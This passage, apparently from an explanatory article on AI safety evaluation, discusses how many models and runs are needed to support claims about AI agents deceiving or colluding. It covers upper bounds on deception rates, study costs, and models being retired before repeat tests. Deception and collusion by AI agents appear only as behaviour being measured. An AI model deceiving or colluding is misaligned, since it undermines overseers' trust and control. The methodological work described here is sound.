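One dangerous case is enough to show that a danger exists, and the company responsible should act without waiting for tests on more models. Other safety decisions need evidence from more models. A regulator writing rules for all agents needs to know how widespread the problem is, and a remedy that works for one model may fail for another.

Showing that agents are safe also takes more than one clean result, although a single case of deception would refute the claim that they never deceive. If a team sees no deception in 299 runs, the true rate could still be almost 1 percent, or nearly 10,000 cases in a million uses. That upper limit applies only to the model, wording and scenario tested.

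A broad study need not cost more to run than a narrow one. At equal prices, 2,400 runs cost the same whether they use one model or eight, as in the comparison above. The extra work is in writing and checking the materials and connecting the software to eight services. That work is substantial for a small team, but shared software and scenario libraries would reduce it, and Bin Tareaf carried out the whole twelve-model audit alone.

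A team that can't run a broad study can make a narrower claim. Ye and colleagues don't expect any single study to test everything. They ask researchers to focus on the choices most likely to affect their claim and to list what they didn't test, so that later studies can test it.

Finally, companies may withdraw the tested models before the study appears. This is a serious problem for precise claims about one version, because a collusion rate measured to within a percentage point is of little use once nobody can run the model. It matters less if the claim is only about the direction of an effect and held across several model families, since that gives some reason to expect the same direction in their successors. Researchers can keep rerunning open models.

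The planned repeat tests that expectation. With the materials already written, running the successors costs about $1,000 in this example. If the original snapshots are still available, the team can run both versions in the same week with the same software, which makes any difference between them much more likely to come from the models.
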